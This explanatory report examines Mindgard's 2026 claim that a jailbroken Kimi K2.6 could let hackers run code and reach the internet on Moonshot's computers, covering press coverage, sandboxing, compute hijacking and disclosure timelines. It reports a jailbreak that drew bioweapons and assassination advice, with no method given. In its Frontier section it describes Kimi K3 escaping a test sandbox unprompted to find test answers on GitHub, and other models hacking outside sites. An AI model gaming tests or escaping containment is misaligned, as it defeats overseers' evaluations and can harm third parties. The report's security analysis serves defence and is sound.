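# The reported weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 that could let hackers use its computing resources (2026)

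## Moonshot, Mindgard and the Kimi jailbreak

In September 2026 the British AI security firm Mindgard said it believed hackers could use a compromised Kimi K2.6, an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to run code on the computing infrastructure behind it and connect to the internet. Very little about this claim is public. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (bdnews24, 2026) covers it in one sentence, without technical detail or any mention of whether Mindgard had tested it. Most of the article is about Mindgard's other finding, that two Kimi models would give advice on biological weapons once researchers had bypassed their safety limits.

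### Moonshot and its models

Moonshot AI is a for-profit company in Beijing. Its legal name is Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd., according to *Kimi OK Computer*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents on an MIT website. The Chinese technology group Alibaba backs the company, according to KDnuggets' *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here's What I Found*. Moonshot uses the name Kimi for nearly everything it makes, including its models, its public chat assistant and a range of products built on both.

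Kimi K2.6 is a model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026 and advertised mainly for programming, long tasks and work by large groups of agents. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step.) According to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.6*, people could download the model or use it through the company's website, app, programming interface or coding product, Kimi Code.

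Moonshot had already released a newer model, Kimi K3, by the time the press reported Mindgard's findings on K2.6. K3 came out on 16 July 2026, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government bodies that test advanced AI. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot AI's help page, *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, describes "K3 Swarm", the second name in Mindgard's findings, as a feature called Agent Swarm that runs on the Kimi K3 model, though news reports call it a model. Agent Swarm dates from January 2026. K2.6 powered it for a while after April, and K3 took over later. When a user submits a large job, a main agent splits it among as many as 300 sub-agents, which work at the same time and send back their main conclusions. In one of Moonshot's examples, the system creates 300 sub-agents to find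 the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches.

The press understandably called K3 Swarm a model, since mobile app users choose it from the same menu as Moonshot's models, according to another of the company's help pages, *Agent Swarm*. Only paying members can use the feature, on Moonshot's website or in its app. Mindgard's two "models" are therefore different kinds of thing. K2.6 is a model that people can use with or without Moonshot, while K3 Swarm, in the form Moonshot sells, is a service the company runs for its customers.

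### Mindgard

Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, began in 2022 as a spin-out of Lancaster University in north-west England. Lancaster University's *Mindgard Ltd* describes its product as an automated assessment that tests customers' AI systems against hundreds of attack scenarios. The firm has bases in London and Boston and recently raised $30 million from investors, according to Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*. Its founder and chief science officer, Peter Garraghan, is also a professor at Lancaster and directs an AI security laboratory there. His two roles may be why the Israeli news site Ynet, in a Hebrew report by וולמן (2026), *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת* ("Dangerous security breach"), placed Mindgard's researchers at the university, although the company is a separate business.

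Mindgard earns its money from organisations that worry about this kind of failure, and a striking finding about a well-known model is good advertising. This commercial interest makes the details more important, but it is hardly a reason to disbelieve the finding, and the firm has a record in the field. Mindgard says in *Offensive Security* that its research has uncovered more than 175 publicly disclosed AI vulnerabilities. Lancaster University lists ChatGPT and the coding tools Cursor and Google Antigravity among the products where Mindgard found problems.

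### Downloading Kimi and using Moonshot's service

K2.6 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters, or weights, and run it on their own computers if they have enough memory. The weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they make up most of the model. K2.6 has about a trillion of them, which fill some 500 gigabytes of memory even at four bits each. An ordinary computer has far less, so the people who run K2.6 themselves are mostly companies, universities and enthusiasts with expensive equipment. K3 is larger, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot released its weights under a more restrictive licence, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, an item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reported.

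Most people who use Kimi never download the model. They use a hosted service, which means the provider runs the model on computers it owns or rents. Customers send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface and receive the model's answers the same way.

Someone who downloads K2.6 and runs it in an office in Berlin sends nothing to Moonshot. If an attacker tricks that copy into running harmful code, the code runs on the computers the office has connected to it, not Moonshot's. Likewise, if a company downloads K2.6 and sells access to it, that company's equipment is at risk. A claim that hackers could run code on Moonshot's computers can therefore only be about Moonshot's hosted service. Ynet identified the computers as Moonshot's, and so did the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor in *Kitajska umetna inteligenca dala navodila za izdelavo biološkega orožja* (2026).

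Safeguards, the measures meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, also work differently in the hosted service and in downloaded copies. Those that come from training are part of the weights, so every downloaded copy includes them. Measures around the model stay with the provider. For example, Moonshot warns users of its agent mode that it may suspend their service if they submit prohibited content, but this does not affect someone running a private copy. If Moonshot finds a weakness in its hosted service, it can fix it for every customer at once, but it cannot change copies already downloaded. Some experts think that open weights increase the risk of misuse for reasons like these, as bdnews24 noted, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) states the same worry in its title.

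### How Kimi runs code for its users

A language model by itself only produces text. If a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, the model can write a program to draw it, but a computer has to run that program. Running code that a model writes or is given is called code execution, and many hosted assistants now do it routinely. The service runs the program and returns the output to the model, which either corrects the program and tries again or presents the result to the user.

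A company takes a risk when it runs programs on its computers that strangers have asked a model to write. The usual protection is a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep the code inside it away from other systems. If a program is faulty or malicious, the damage should stay inside the sandbox, which the company can delete afterwards.

Moonshot intends for customers to use Kimi to run code and search the internet, and is fairly open about both. Moonshot AI's *Agent features & limitations* explains that Kimi's standard agent mode runs in the cloud and cannot directly reach files on the user's own computer or a company's internal network. A task usually takes 5 to 20 minutes and continues in the background if the user leaves the page. The same guide lists "sandbox startup" among the usual reasons a Kimi-built website fails to work. Moonshot AI's *What can Kimi do?* explains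 that Kimi automatically determines when a question calls for an internet search.

Moonshot has also offered code execution to software developers. Moonshot AI's *How to Use Official Tools in Kimi API*, a guide whose worked example uses K2.6, lists a ready-made tool for running Python and another for running JavaScript. Developers can use these tools without setting up a computer of their own, and Moonshot says its platform takes care of "isolation". A later version of the guide, published after the release of K3, still includes both tools. The current version, which uses K3.1 Pro in its example, no longer names either among the tools to try. Moonshot gives no reason for the change. The change does not amount to an admission of a weakness, because companies often drop and rename such tools, and bdnews24 did not connect Mindgard's claim with any particular feature of Kimi.

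The place where Kimi's code runs thus depends on how a person uses it:

| Way of using Kimi K2.6 | Where the model runs | Where the code it writes runs |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The user's own or rented computers | Wherever the user chooses to run it |
| Kimi's standard agent mode | Moonshot's own or rented computers | A sandbox in the cloud |
| Programming interface, with the developer's own tools | Moonshot's own or rented computers | The developer's computers |
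| Programming interface, with Moonshot's code-running tools (while it offered them) | Moonshot's own or rented computers | Moonshot's platform |

The phrase "own or rented" matters here because Kimi's agent products run on Alibaba Cloud, according to *Deep Dive*, an article on the supplier's blog. The article also gives the fullest public description of the sandbox, which Moonshot's help pages mention without describing how it is made. At busy times, the products handle tens of thousands of requests at once, each with its own separate computing resources. *Deep Dive* explains that agents run code that a model has written and nobody has checked, so the sandbox has to protect other users and the host system. Each task gets a small virtual machine, in effect a simulated computer, and the hardware enforces the separation between them. Further rules limit which sandboxes can communicate with one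 another and which stored files each can read. A paused sandbox can keep its memory and temporary files and resume within seconds.

If this arrangement still held in July 2026, some of the computing resources that the press called Moonshot's were Alibaba machines that Moonshot rented. But the article is marketing, and it describes an earlier generation of products. Its main examples are Deep Research and OK Computer, an agent mode that Moonshot launched in test form in September 2025 and that ran on the older K2 model. The AI Agent Index also covers OK Computer. It lists more than 20 tools that the agent could use, including a terminal (a window for typing commands directly to a computer), and its entry for "sandboxing and containment approaches" is "None found". Both accounts can be true, because the index reflects what its researchers could find in public, and a company can have a good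 sandbox without publishing anything about it. These documents don't show whether K2.6 used the same sandbox or how well its sandbox worked.

### The jailbreak

In July 2026 Mindgard found that it could jailbreak both K2.6 and K3 Swarm, which means using instructions to get an AI model to ignore the limits its developer trained or built into it. The jailbroken models gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations, and this was the finding that made the news. K3 came out on 16 July, so the work on K3 Swarm probably took place within about two weeks of the model's release. Garraghan told the BBC that a jailbroken Kimi would also "freely offer up recommendations about other topics that are also nefarious", which means that the harmful material went beyond what the researchers had asked for.

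These reports rest on Mindgard's own account, which it published on its blog on 12 September and the BBC then reported. According to Ynet, Moonshot did not reject the findings, which lends them some support. How dangerous the answers were is much harder to judge. bdnews24 wrote of "advice", Ynet of instructions, and Monitor of *detailed* instructions. The difference matters because a working procedure would be a serious danger, while a general outline found in any textbook would be embarrassing for Moonshot. bdnews24 quoted no biologist or weapons expert, so "advice", the weakest of the three descriptions, is the safest to use.

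The jailbreak does not depend on whose computers run the model. Someone who gets harmful advice from K2.6 on Moonshot's website might well get it from a downloaded copy too, with fewer safeguards to overcome. Mindgard's claim about computing infrastructure is narrower because it requires Moonshot's own service to run the code the model writes.

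## What was reported about the weakness

Mindgard's claim about the computers behind Kimi takes up one sentence in bdnews24's article of 30 September 2026. Ynet's Hebrew article of 1 October gave it one sentence and part of the summary under the headline. All three passages are journalists' paraphrases that don't quote Mindgard at length, and they differ on points that affect how serious the claim is.

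### How each outlet worded the claim

According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*, Mindgard "believed" that hackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on "its computing infrastructure" and go online. The article used a firmer verb, "found", for Mindgard's jailbreak. A security firm that had run its own code without authorization would normally say so, since that would be a bigger story than a suspicion. "Believed" therefore probably means that Mindgard inferred the weakness from something it saw and did not fully test it, though a cautious journalist may have softened the wording.

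"Compromised" is vague too. Security researchers usually call a system compromised when an attacker has gained some control over it. Here the word probably means "jailbroken", because the jailbreak is the only attack on Kimi that bdnews24 described, but the article does not connect the two words. If they mean different things, hackers would need another way to gain control of the model.

In the main text of the Ynet report by וולמן, Mindgard "claims", following its test, that "at least" Kimi K2.6 could let hackers run code on Moonshot's computing resources and connect to the internet. This version does not require anyone to compromise the model first, and the mention of a test makes the claim sound better supported than it does in bdnews24. However, the only test Ynet had described by that point was the jailbreak, and getting a model to ignore its limits does not show what its code can reach.

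Ynet's summary makes an even stronger claim, that the researchers "identified a weakness" that could let hackers "take over" computing resources. Taking over a computer involves much more than running code on it. Moonshot's customers run code in its sandbox every day when they ask Kimi for a chart or a website, but they control nothing outside it. "Take over" suggests compute hijacking, which means using someone else's computers for one's own purposes without permission. Ynet's main text doesn't support the stronger wording, which probably comes from shortening the claim to half a sentence.

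Ynet's headline could also mislead. It opens with "Dangerous security breach", but the rest of the headline is about Chinese AI models teaching researchers to make biological weapons, so "breach" refers to the jailbreak. Neither outlet reported a break-in at Moonshot.

| | bdnews24 | Ynet's summary | Ynet's main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard's position | It "believed" this | Researchers "identified a weakness" | It "claims" this, following its test |
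| Condition | The model is "compromised" | None given | None given |
| Whose computers | "Its" | Not specified | Moonshot's |
| What hackers could do | Run code and connect to the internet | Take over computing resources | Run code and connect to the internet |
| Possible result | A launchpad for cyber-attacks | None given | The model is exposed to attack |

### Whose computers

bdnews24 did not name the owner of the computers. In its sentence, "its computing infrastructure" most naturally means the computers that K2.6 runs on. Read literally, that could cover both Moonshot's hosted service and downloaded copies on other people's machines.

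Ynet and the Slovenian magazine Monitor both specified that the computing resources were Moonshot's. They are probably right, because people who download K2.6 decide for themselves what the code it writes can reach, so Mindgard could hardly make a general claim about their computers. But Ynet did not explain how it knew, and its reporter may have started from an ambiguous sentence and chosen the most likely reading. Whose machines are at risk is therefore less certain than the rest of the claim.

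### Attacks from Kimi and attacks on Kimi

The two outlets also described different dangers. bdnews24 wrote that the weakness could turn Kimi into a "launchpad for cyber-attacks", meaning a base for attacking others. Ynet wrote that the weakness leaves Kimi itself exposed to a possible attack. The Hebrew pronoun for what is exposed is masculine and singular, which fits the model but not Moonshot's "resources", which is plural.

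These risks have different victims. If hackers used Moonshot's computers to attack a hospital in Lyon, the hospital would suffer the damage, even if its staff had never heard of Kimi. When they traced the attack, they would find an address belonging to Moonshot or its cloud supplier, which would help the hackers hide. Moonshot might lose some computing time and a good deal of its reputation, but its own files could be untouched.

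An attack on Kimi itself would harm Moonshot and perhaps its customers. Hackers might try to disrupt the service or steal data from it, and they could do so without attacking anyone else.

One weakness could create both risks, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A program confined to a sandbox could still attack outsiders if it had unrestricted internet access, and another program might reach Moonshot's files from a machine without that access. bdnews24's version fits what both reports describe slightly better, because someone needs to run code and go online to attack a third party. Ynet did not explain why the same abilities would endanger the model, and its wording may be a loose translation of the idea that hackers could use the system to attack others.

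### From Mindgard's blog to the press

bdnews24 did not specify whether Mindgard's blog post of 12 September included the claim about computing infrastructure, so Mindgard may have made the claim there, in conversation with the BBC, or both. bdnews24 credited the BBC for much of its article, and Ynet quoted remarks that Mindgard's founder, Garraghan, made to the BBC.

bdnews24's article appeared eighteen days after the blog post. The Indian news organisation Mathrubhumi, writing in Malayalam, and then Ynet followed within 24 hours. The headline and summary of Mathrubhumi's *Kimi AI Security Flaw* (2026) are about biological weapons, assassinations and Moonshot's investigation. The timing suggests that the BBC's report, rather than the blog post, prompted this coverage. The press does not seem to have covered the infrastructure claim again.

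Mindgard is the only source that either bdnews24 or Ynet gave for the claim, so their articles do not independently confirm it. Neither outlet reported doing its own tests of Kimi. bdnews24 named one outside expert, Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, who commented on regulation and on prosecuting people who misuse AI. Independent confirmation would have to come from someone who examined the service without relying on Mindgard's account, such as another security firm or Moonshot's cloud supplier. Moonshot could also confirm a weakness in its own service.

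Both bdnews24 and Ynet named K2.6 and mentioned running code and connecting to the internet, so these details probably come from Mindgard or the BBC. A detail that only one of the two reported, such as the launchpad, could have come from the same source or from a journalist's rewriting.

### What the reports leave out

The passages about the claim omit most of what a reader would need to judge it:

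- They describe no demonstration. It is unclear whether Mindgard ran any code on the infrastructure, saw signs that it could, or reasoned from the way Kimi works.
- They do not identify the part of Moonshot's service involved. Moonshot offered K2.6 through several products, and a weakness in one need not exist in the others.
- They do not explain how far the access would go. Hackers might be confined to a sandbox, or they might achieve a sandbox escape, which means reaching systems that the sandbox was meant to keep out of reach. Neither outlet mentioned an escape.
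- They do not address other users. A weakness that exposed customers' files or conversations would be far worse than one that let hackers misuse only their own session.
- They mention no known misuse. Both outlets wrote about what hackers *could* do.
- They do not settle whether K3 Swarm has the same weakness. bdnews24 named only K2.6, while Ynet's "at least" leaves room for other models. Mindgard may have suspected K3 Swarm too, or may have had nothing to say about it.
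- They mention neither a fix nor a CVE record, which is a numbered public entry for a known security flaw. The lack of a CVE number in the articles means little, because companies often fix flaws in hosted services without creating one.

Insurance Journal (2026) reported in August that K3 had broken out of a sandbox, but that test used a different model and the tester's own setup, so it does not fill these gaps.

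Mindgard may have had good reason to leave some of this out. According to Ynet, Garraghan defended the decision to publish partly by saying that key details of the jailbreak method had stayed private. Details of how to run code on another company's computers would need at least as much care. But a security firm can say whether it tested a weakness, which product it tested and whether other customers were at risk without giving hackers a method.

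## What running code on Moonshot's computers would and would not mean

Running code on Moonshot's computers is a normal part of using Kimi, so hackers being able to do it is not alarming in itself. The danger depends on what the code can reach, and there are roughly four possibilities.

### Four levels of access

The most limited case is running code inside the sandbox, which the service is designed to allow. A hacker who got no further could use up some computing time and ruin the files in their own session. Other customers would not notice, and Moonshot might not either.

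A hacker could do more harm if the code could also reach the internet. Some sandboxes block every outside connection, some allow a short list of websites, and others allow almost anything. A sandbox's connection is separate from Kimi's web search. When Kimi looks something up, Moonshot's software can fetch the page and pass the text to the model, so the sandbox needs no connection of its own. A hacker attacking a third party would need the sandbox itself to have an open connection, which lets a program contact computers anywhere. Neither bdnews24 nor Ynet specified which kind of connection Mindgard meant. If Mindgard meant only web search, it was describing a feature that Moonshot advertises.

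An escape to the physical computer running the sandbox would be much more serious. That computer usually runs many other sandboxes at the same time, so the escaped code might interfere with other people's tasks. Specialists often reserve the term "sandbox escape" for this, but journalists use it more loosely, even for reaching an ordinary website that was off limits. In the looser sense, internet access from Kimi's sandbox would be an escape only if Moonshot had meant to block it.

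Hackers who escaped from one sandbox might reach a few other customers' data, but to control the whole service they would usually also need the passwords or digital keys that its administrators use. At worst, hackers with those could read customers' files, shut the service down or start new machines at Moonshot's expense.

| Access | Who could suffer | Part of the reported claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Running code in the sandbox | Moonshot, slightly | Yes |
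| Reaching the internet from the sandbox | Outsiders whom the hackers attack | Yes |
| Escaping to the machine underneath | Moonshot, and customers whose tasks share the machine | No |
| Controlling many machines or reaching other users' data | Moonshot and its customers in general | No, apart from "take over" in Ynet's summary |

The Slovenian magazine Monitor wrote that breaking the model's security structures could let hackers run their own code on Moonshot's computing capacity and set up a web connection. It, too, described no access beyond that. This supports reading bdnews24's "compromised" as "jailbroken", though Monitor may only have been interpreting the same ambiguous sentence.

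### What "take over" would involve

The summary of the Ynet report by וולמן suggests compute hijacking on a large scale, which is usually done for money. Hijackers may, for example, mine cryptocurrency, which means making computers do long calculations in return for digital coins. The electricity and equipment can easily cost more than the coins are worth, so criminals prefer machines that someone else pays for. A Microsoft blog post describes how intruders who get into an organisation's cloud account create large numbers of virtual machines there, choose the types that mine fastest and set them to work at the organisation's expense.

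Running code in a Kimi sandbox would not give hackers anything like that. If Kimi still uses the small virtual machines that Alibaba Cloud described, each has limited computing power, and a typical task lasts only 5 to 20 minutes. A hacker could get more of these machines only by starting more tasks, as any customer can. The most valuable computers, which run K2.6 itself, would be separate, because the model fills 500 gigabytes of memory and does not fit in a small virtual machine.

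Compute hijacking can also be minor. Someone who mined cryptocurrency in a sandbox for ten minutes without Moonshot's permission would be hijacking its computers, so there is some truth in "take over", but most readers would picture something much larger.

### What the claim depends on

Mindgard's claim describes a real danger only if four things are true. The press reported one as a finding and two as beliefs, and did not address the fourth.

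| Premise | How the press reported it |
|---|---|
| Hackers can bypass Kimi's safeguards | Found |
| The code runs on Moonshot's machines | Stated as a belief |
| The code can reach the internet | Stated as a belief |
| Quotas and monitoring would not stop misuse | Not addressed |

The premise about safeguards has the best support, because Mindgard did jailbreak K2.6. But Mindgard's claim goes slightly further than its finding. Garraghan told the BBC, "Once the jailbreak works it will talk about any topic", in remarks that Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026) reprinted. Talking about an attack is different from writing and running a working program for one. A model that gives advice on biological weapons would probably also write harmful code, but neither bdnews24 nor Ynet reported that Mindgard had tried this.

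UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, found something similar in the newer model, K3. They reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and they described no jailbreak. This makes it more plausible that K2.6's safeguards are weak against the same requests, though the two models may differ.

It is plausible that the code ran on Moonshot's machines if Mindgard used Kimi's standard agent mode, which runs code in the cloud. That would not be true if Mindgard had used the programming interface with its own tools, but a security firm is unlikely to confuse the two. A more likely mistake would be relying on the model's description of what it could do. Language models often produce confident accounts of programs they never ran and websites they never visited, so a jailbroken Kimi's statement that it had internet access would be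 poor evidence.

The assumption that the sandbox has internet access matters more, because without a connection hackers couldn't use it to attack anyone else. A security firm can check for a connection quickly and harmlessly, but Mindgard may have decided that even this would be improper on another company's computers.

How serious the weakness is may depend on quotas and monitoring. A quota limits how long a task can run, how much computing power it can use or how many tasks one customer can start. Monitoring means watching for signs of abuse, such as a sandbox suddenly contacting thousands of outside computers. Companies that rent out servers routinely do both, because some customers always misuse the servers. Moonshot's warning about suspending users suggests that it checks at least some requests, but doesn't show whether it watches what programs do in the sandbox. Its cloud supplier might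 also watch for abuse.

A two-minute connection is a poor base for an attack. One of the tests UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model works faster, and some attacks are much simpler, but a service that ends each task after a few minutes and detects strange traffic would still be an awkward place to work from.

### The objection that this is an ordinary feature

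A sceptic could reply that Mindgard merely described the product. Moonshot AI built K2.6 to run code, and its description of the model advertises "proactive autonomous execution", meaning work done without waiting for instructions at each step. Hackers can also rent an ordinary server for a few dollars a month, with a full internet connection and no model that might refuse a request. On this view, they have little reason to use Kimi's sandbox.

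Internet access and failed safeguards together change what the feature can be used for. A rented server does only what its user knows how to make it do. With a jailbroken Kimi and internet access, someone could describe an attack in plain words, and the model would write the code, read the error messages and try again. The person would need less skill and could hide behind Moonshot's IP address.

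How much help this would be depends on how good K2.6 is at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI did not publish a score for K2.6, but their results for other models give a rough ceiling. They described GLM-5.2 as the most capable open-weight model in cyber operations as of June 2026. K2.6, also open-weight, had been available since April, so it presumably ranked lower. In the simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 of the 32 steps, K3 reached step 17, and the best American models averaged 28.5. The simulated network had no defenders, so real companies should be harder to attack.

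K2.6 working alone would therefore probably be a mediocre hacker. It might still be useful to someone who had a plan and needed help with the programming. Many real victims also have weaker defences than a large company. The same study suggests that K2.6 would struggle to break out of a well-built sandbox by itself. The testers gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most severe result, which was running arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A skilled human might be able to escape, with or without Kimi's help.

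Hackers can already run downloaded copies of K2.6 with internet access and no safeguards, whatever Moonshot does about its own service. But that takes expensive equipment and some knowledge, while the hosted service needs only an account. The weakness Mindgard described would therefore matter most to unskilled attackers and to Moonshot, whose computers would run the attacks.

The risk also depends on how Moonshot protects its computers from harmful code. Researchers have jailbroken so many models that a careful company should expect its own to fail sometimes, and should build the sandbox so that harmful code can do little damage. If Moonshot did that, Mindgard's jailbreak would be embarrassing but would add little risk to the computers. The risk would be greater if Moonshot relied mainly on the model refusing bad requests, because the jailbreak would have removed its main protection.

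### When Kimi K3 left a test sandbox

In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox during a test. The report resembles Mindgard's claim at first sight, since both involve a Moonshot model, a sandbox and the internet.

Frontier was testing how well K3 handled defensive security tasks. Ticong (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that K3 explored its surroundings and discovered that it could reach GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Without being told to, it downloaded the official files for the test and searched them for the answers. Frontier's researchers called this "specification gaming", which means achieving the measured goal in a way the tester did not intend.

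The escape was fairly modest. Frontier had expected the sandbox to prevent outside access, but its settings allowed some outside connections, including those to GitHub, and K3 used one of them to reach the internet. Frontier did not report that the model broke into the machine running the sandbox or gained control of other computers. Frontier lost a valid test result, but the test harmed nobody else.

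Early coverage made the episode sound worse than it was. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that K3 had found its way out of a sandbox "from the British government's AI Security Institute", which could suggest that the model had got past a government laboratory's security. A fuller version in Insurance Journal explained that Frontier had run the test on its own, using free software from the institute. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, used an AI-generated summary that placed the tests in the UK, but it also recorded that the model had exploited a configuration flaw and caused no direct harm.

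Frontier and the institute disagreed about who was to blame. Frontier said it had not intentionally allowed internet access and described the problem as a leak in the sandbox. The institute replied that its software had no "inherent vulnerability" and that users were responsible for their own settings, for which it had published guidance. The institute has the better case on the narrow question of whether its software was flawed, because the settings left the connection open. Still, security specialists had overlooked that connection in their own test. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* also reported Frontier's warning that other capable models could probably find the same kind of shortcut.

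Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that K3's lack of internal limits made it "a very good hacking model". The test is weak evidence for that, because K3 found a permitted connection and downloaded public files, which takes persistence more than hacking skill. The government testers also ranked it well below the best models.

The test provides little evidence for or against Mindgard's claim. It involved a different model and sandbox, and K3 acted without instructions, whereas Mindgard was worried about hackers deliberately misusing a model. A company could solve one of these problems and still have the other, since a model that refuses every hacker might still go onto GitHub by itself to find an answer. The Frontier case does show that a sandbox can have more internet access than its owner realises. Moonshot could have made the same kind of mistake, but the Frontier case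 is not evidence that it did.

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got out of test environments that summer, according to Insurance Journal, and hacked outside institutions that had no part in the tests, including Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. These models, too, acted without being told to. The cases show how much damage can be done with internet access and make bdnews24's idea of a "launchpad for cyber-attacks" more believable, although the companies involved had stronger models than K2.6.

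### Real attacks on AI systems

Criminals have also attacked the computers behind AI products directly. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (26 August 2026) describes three such break-ins, each involving different software that organisations use to build their own AI services. LiteLLM passes requests from a company's applications to AI models, RAGFlow helps models answer questions from a company's documents, and Kestra runs automated sequences of tasks.

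In all three cases the intruders sought keys or other data, and in two they also set out to mine cryptocurrency. In the LiteLLM case they stole the digital keys that the organisation used to pay for AI models, read its database, arranged to keep their access and prepared the machine for mining. They also tried to remove rival mining software. The RAGFlow intruders went after keys that users entered into the system, and Microsoft saw no sign of mining. In the Kestra case the intruders installed mining software and collected information from other programs running alongside.

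The organisations running the software were the main victims. They lost computing power to the miners, and anyone holding a stolen key could use AI models at their expense. A thief may also be able to use a stolen key to reach data that customers entrusted to the organisation. These were full compute hijackings, and in at least two cases the intruders reached well beyond a closed-off space for running code.

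These break-ins show that criminals see AI systems as worth attacking and know how to make money from them, but not that jailbreaking a chatbot leads to the same result. Microsoft said the intruders probably got in through weaknesses in software that the organisations had left open to the internet, and it did not describe anyone persuading a model to ignore its limits.

The Kestra case is the closest to Mindgard's claim because Kestra is designed to run tasks. The intruders used this ordinary feature to attack its owner, which shows that an intended feature can be dangerous. But they probably got past the login first, while Kimi's customers have permission to run code from the start. Kestra also ran close to other programs' passwords and keys, which led to much of the harm. If Moonshot still gives each task its own virtual machine and keeps valuable keys out of it, a hacker in the sandbox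 would find much less to steal.

Microsoft also had better evidence than anyone has published about Kimi. It had activity records from the affected machines, so it could separate what it saw from what it inferred. For RAGFlow, for example, it had high confidence that the intruders came in through the exposed application but low confidence about which flaw, if any, let them run code. Mindgard was testing Kimi from the outside and would not normally have such records. Moonshot and its cloud supplier probably do, so they could much more easily find out how far code in Kimi's sandbox can reach.

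## When Moonshot was told and whether Mindgard should have published

Moonshot had 47 days to check its records before Mindgard published its blog post. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July 2026 and followed up a week later, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*. The post appeared on 12 September. Mindgard said that Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment that month.

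### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first email |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Mindgard emails Moonshot | 0 |
| About 3 August | Mindgard follows up | 7 |
| 12 September | Mindgard publishes its blog post | 47 |
| Some time in September | The BBC asks Moonshot for comment, and Moonshot then contacts Mindgard | Between 36 and 65 |

Neither bdnews24 nor Ynet makes clear whether Moonshot got in touch before or after the blog post. If the company was still silent on 12 September, Mindgard had waited nearly seven weeks and had little reason to expect an answer. If Moonshot had already replied, Mindgard published just as talks were starting, and waiting a few more weeks might have produced a fix. It is somewhat more likely that Moonshot got in touch after the post, because journalists usually ask for comment shortly before they publish, and the articles that drew on the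 BBC's report appeared on 30 September and 1 October. But Mindgard may have briefed the BBC before publishing its post, as companies often do.

These dates come from Mindgard, though neither outlet reported that Moonshot disputed them. The contents of the July email are unknown. bdnews24 described both the jailbreak and the infrastructure weakness, then immediately wrote that Mindgard "alerted" Moonshot, so the email probably covered both. If it covered only the jailbreak, Moonshot may have first heard about the weakness in its computers from the blog post or a journalist, and the 47 days would do little to justify publication.

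### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Coordinated disclosure means telling a product's maker about a flaw privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing. Most researchers set a deadline, since a company without one can delay the fix indefinitely. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let makers decide when to publish, according to an FAQ by Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding security flaws. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Project Zero then adopted a 90-day deadline, and by July 2025 makers had fixed all but 95 of 2,131 flaws before the team published them.

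Organisations disagree about how long the wait before publication should be. CERT/CC, an American centre that helps researchers and companies handle flaws together, has one of the shorter deadlines. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes 45 days after the initial report whether or not a fix exists, though it may move the date in unusual cases. The centre considers 45 days "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and thinks a shorter one would not help. It counts from its first attempt at contact, so a company cannot delay publication by ignoring its emails. Under that rule, Mindgard could have published on 10 September, two days before it did.

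Mindgard published far too early by the standard of Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which was in force at the time. Companies had 90 days to release a fix, and Project Zero then waited another 30 days before giving details. Moonshot would have had until 25 October.

Project Zero has since changed its policy. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that the team would publish 90 days after a report, fixed or not, and would cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It made the change because AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws much faster, so an unpublished flaw is less likely to stay secret. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027.

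| Policy | Waiting period | Earliest date for a flaw reported on 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, serious flaws, from January 2027 | 30 days | 26 August |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | 10 September |
| Mindgard's actual wait | 47 days | 12 September |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | 60 days | 25 September |
| Project Zero, current | 90 days | 25 October |

Fox (2026), however, argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, on the software company Red Hat's blog, that the speed of AI cannot override the need for a process run by people and based on trust. The shorter deadlines show that some experienced researchers now regard 47 days as long enough, at least for the most serious flaws. But they came two months after Mindgard's post, so they are not evidence that the post followed the custom of the time.

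### Mindgard's own policy

Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* contains two different deadlines. Its introduction sets a limit of 90 days, but under its detailed timeline Mindgard publishes 30 days after its first report. The shorter deadline may be meant for companies that do not reply, since the timeline covers them just before it, but the wording does not limit it to them. Mindgard also keeps the right to change the schedule at its "sole discretion". The Kimi post came 17 days after the shorter deadline and 43 days before the longer one, so each company could cite the policy in its own favour.

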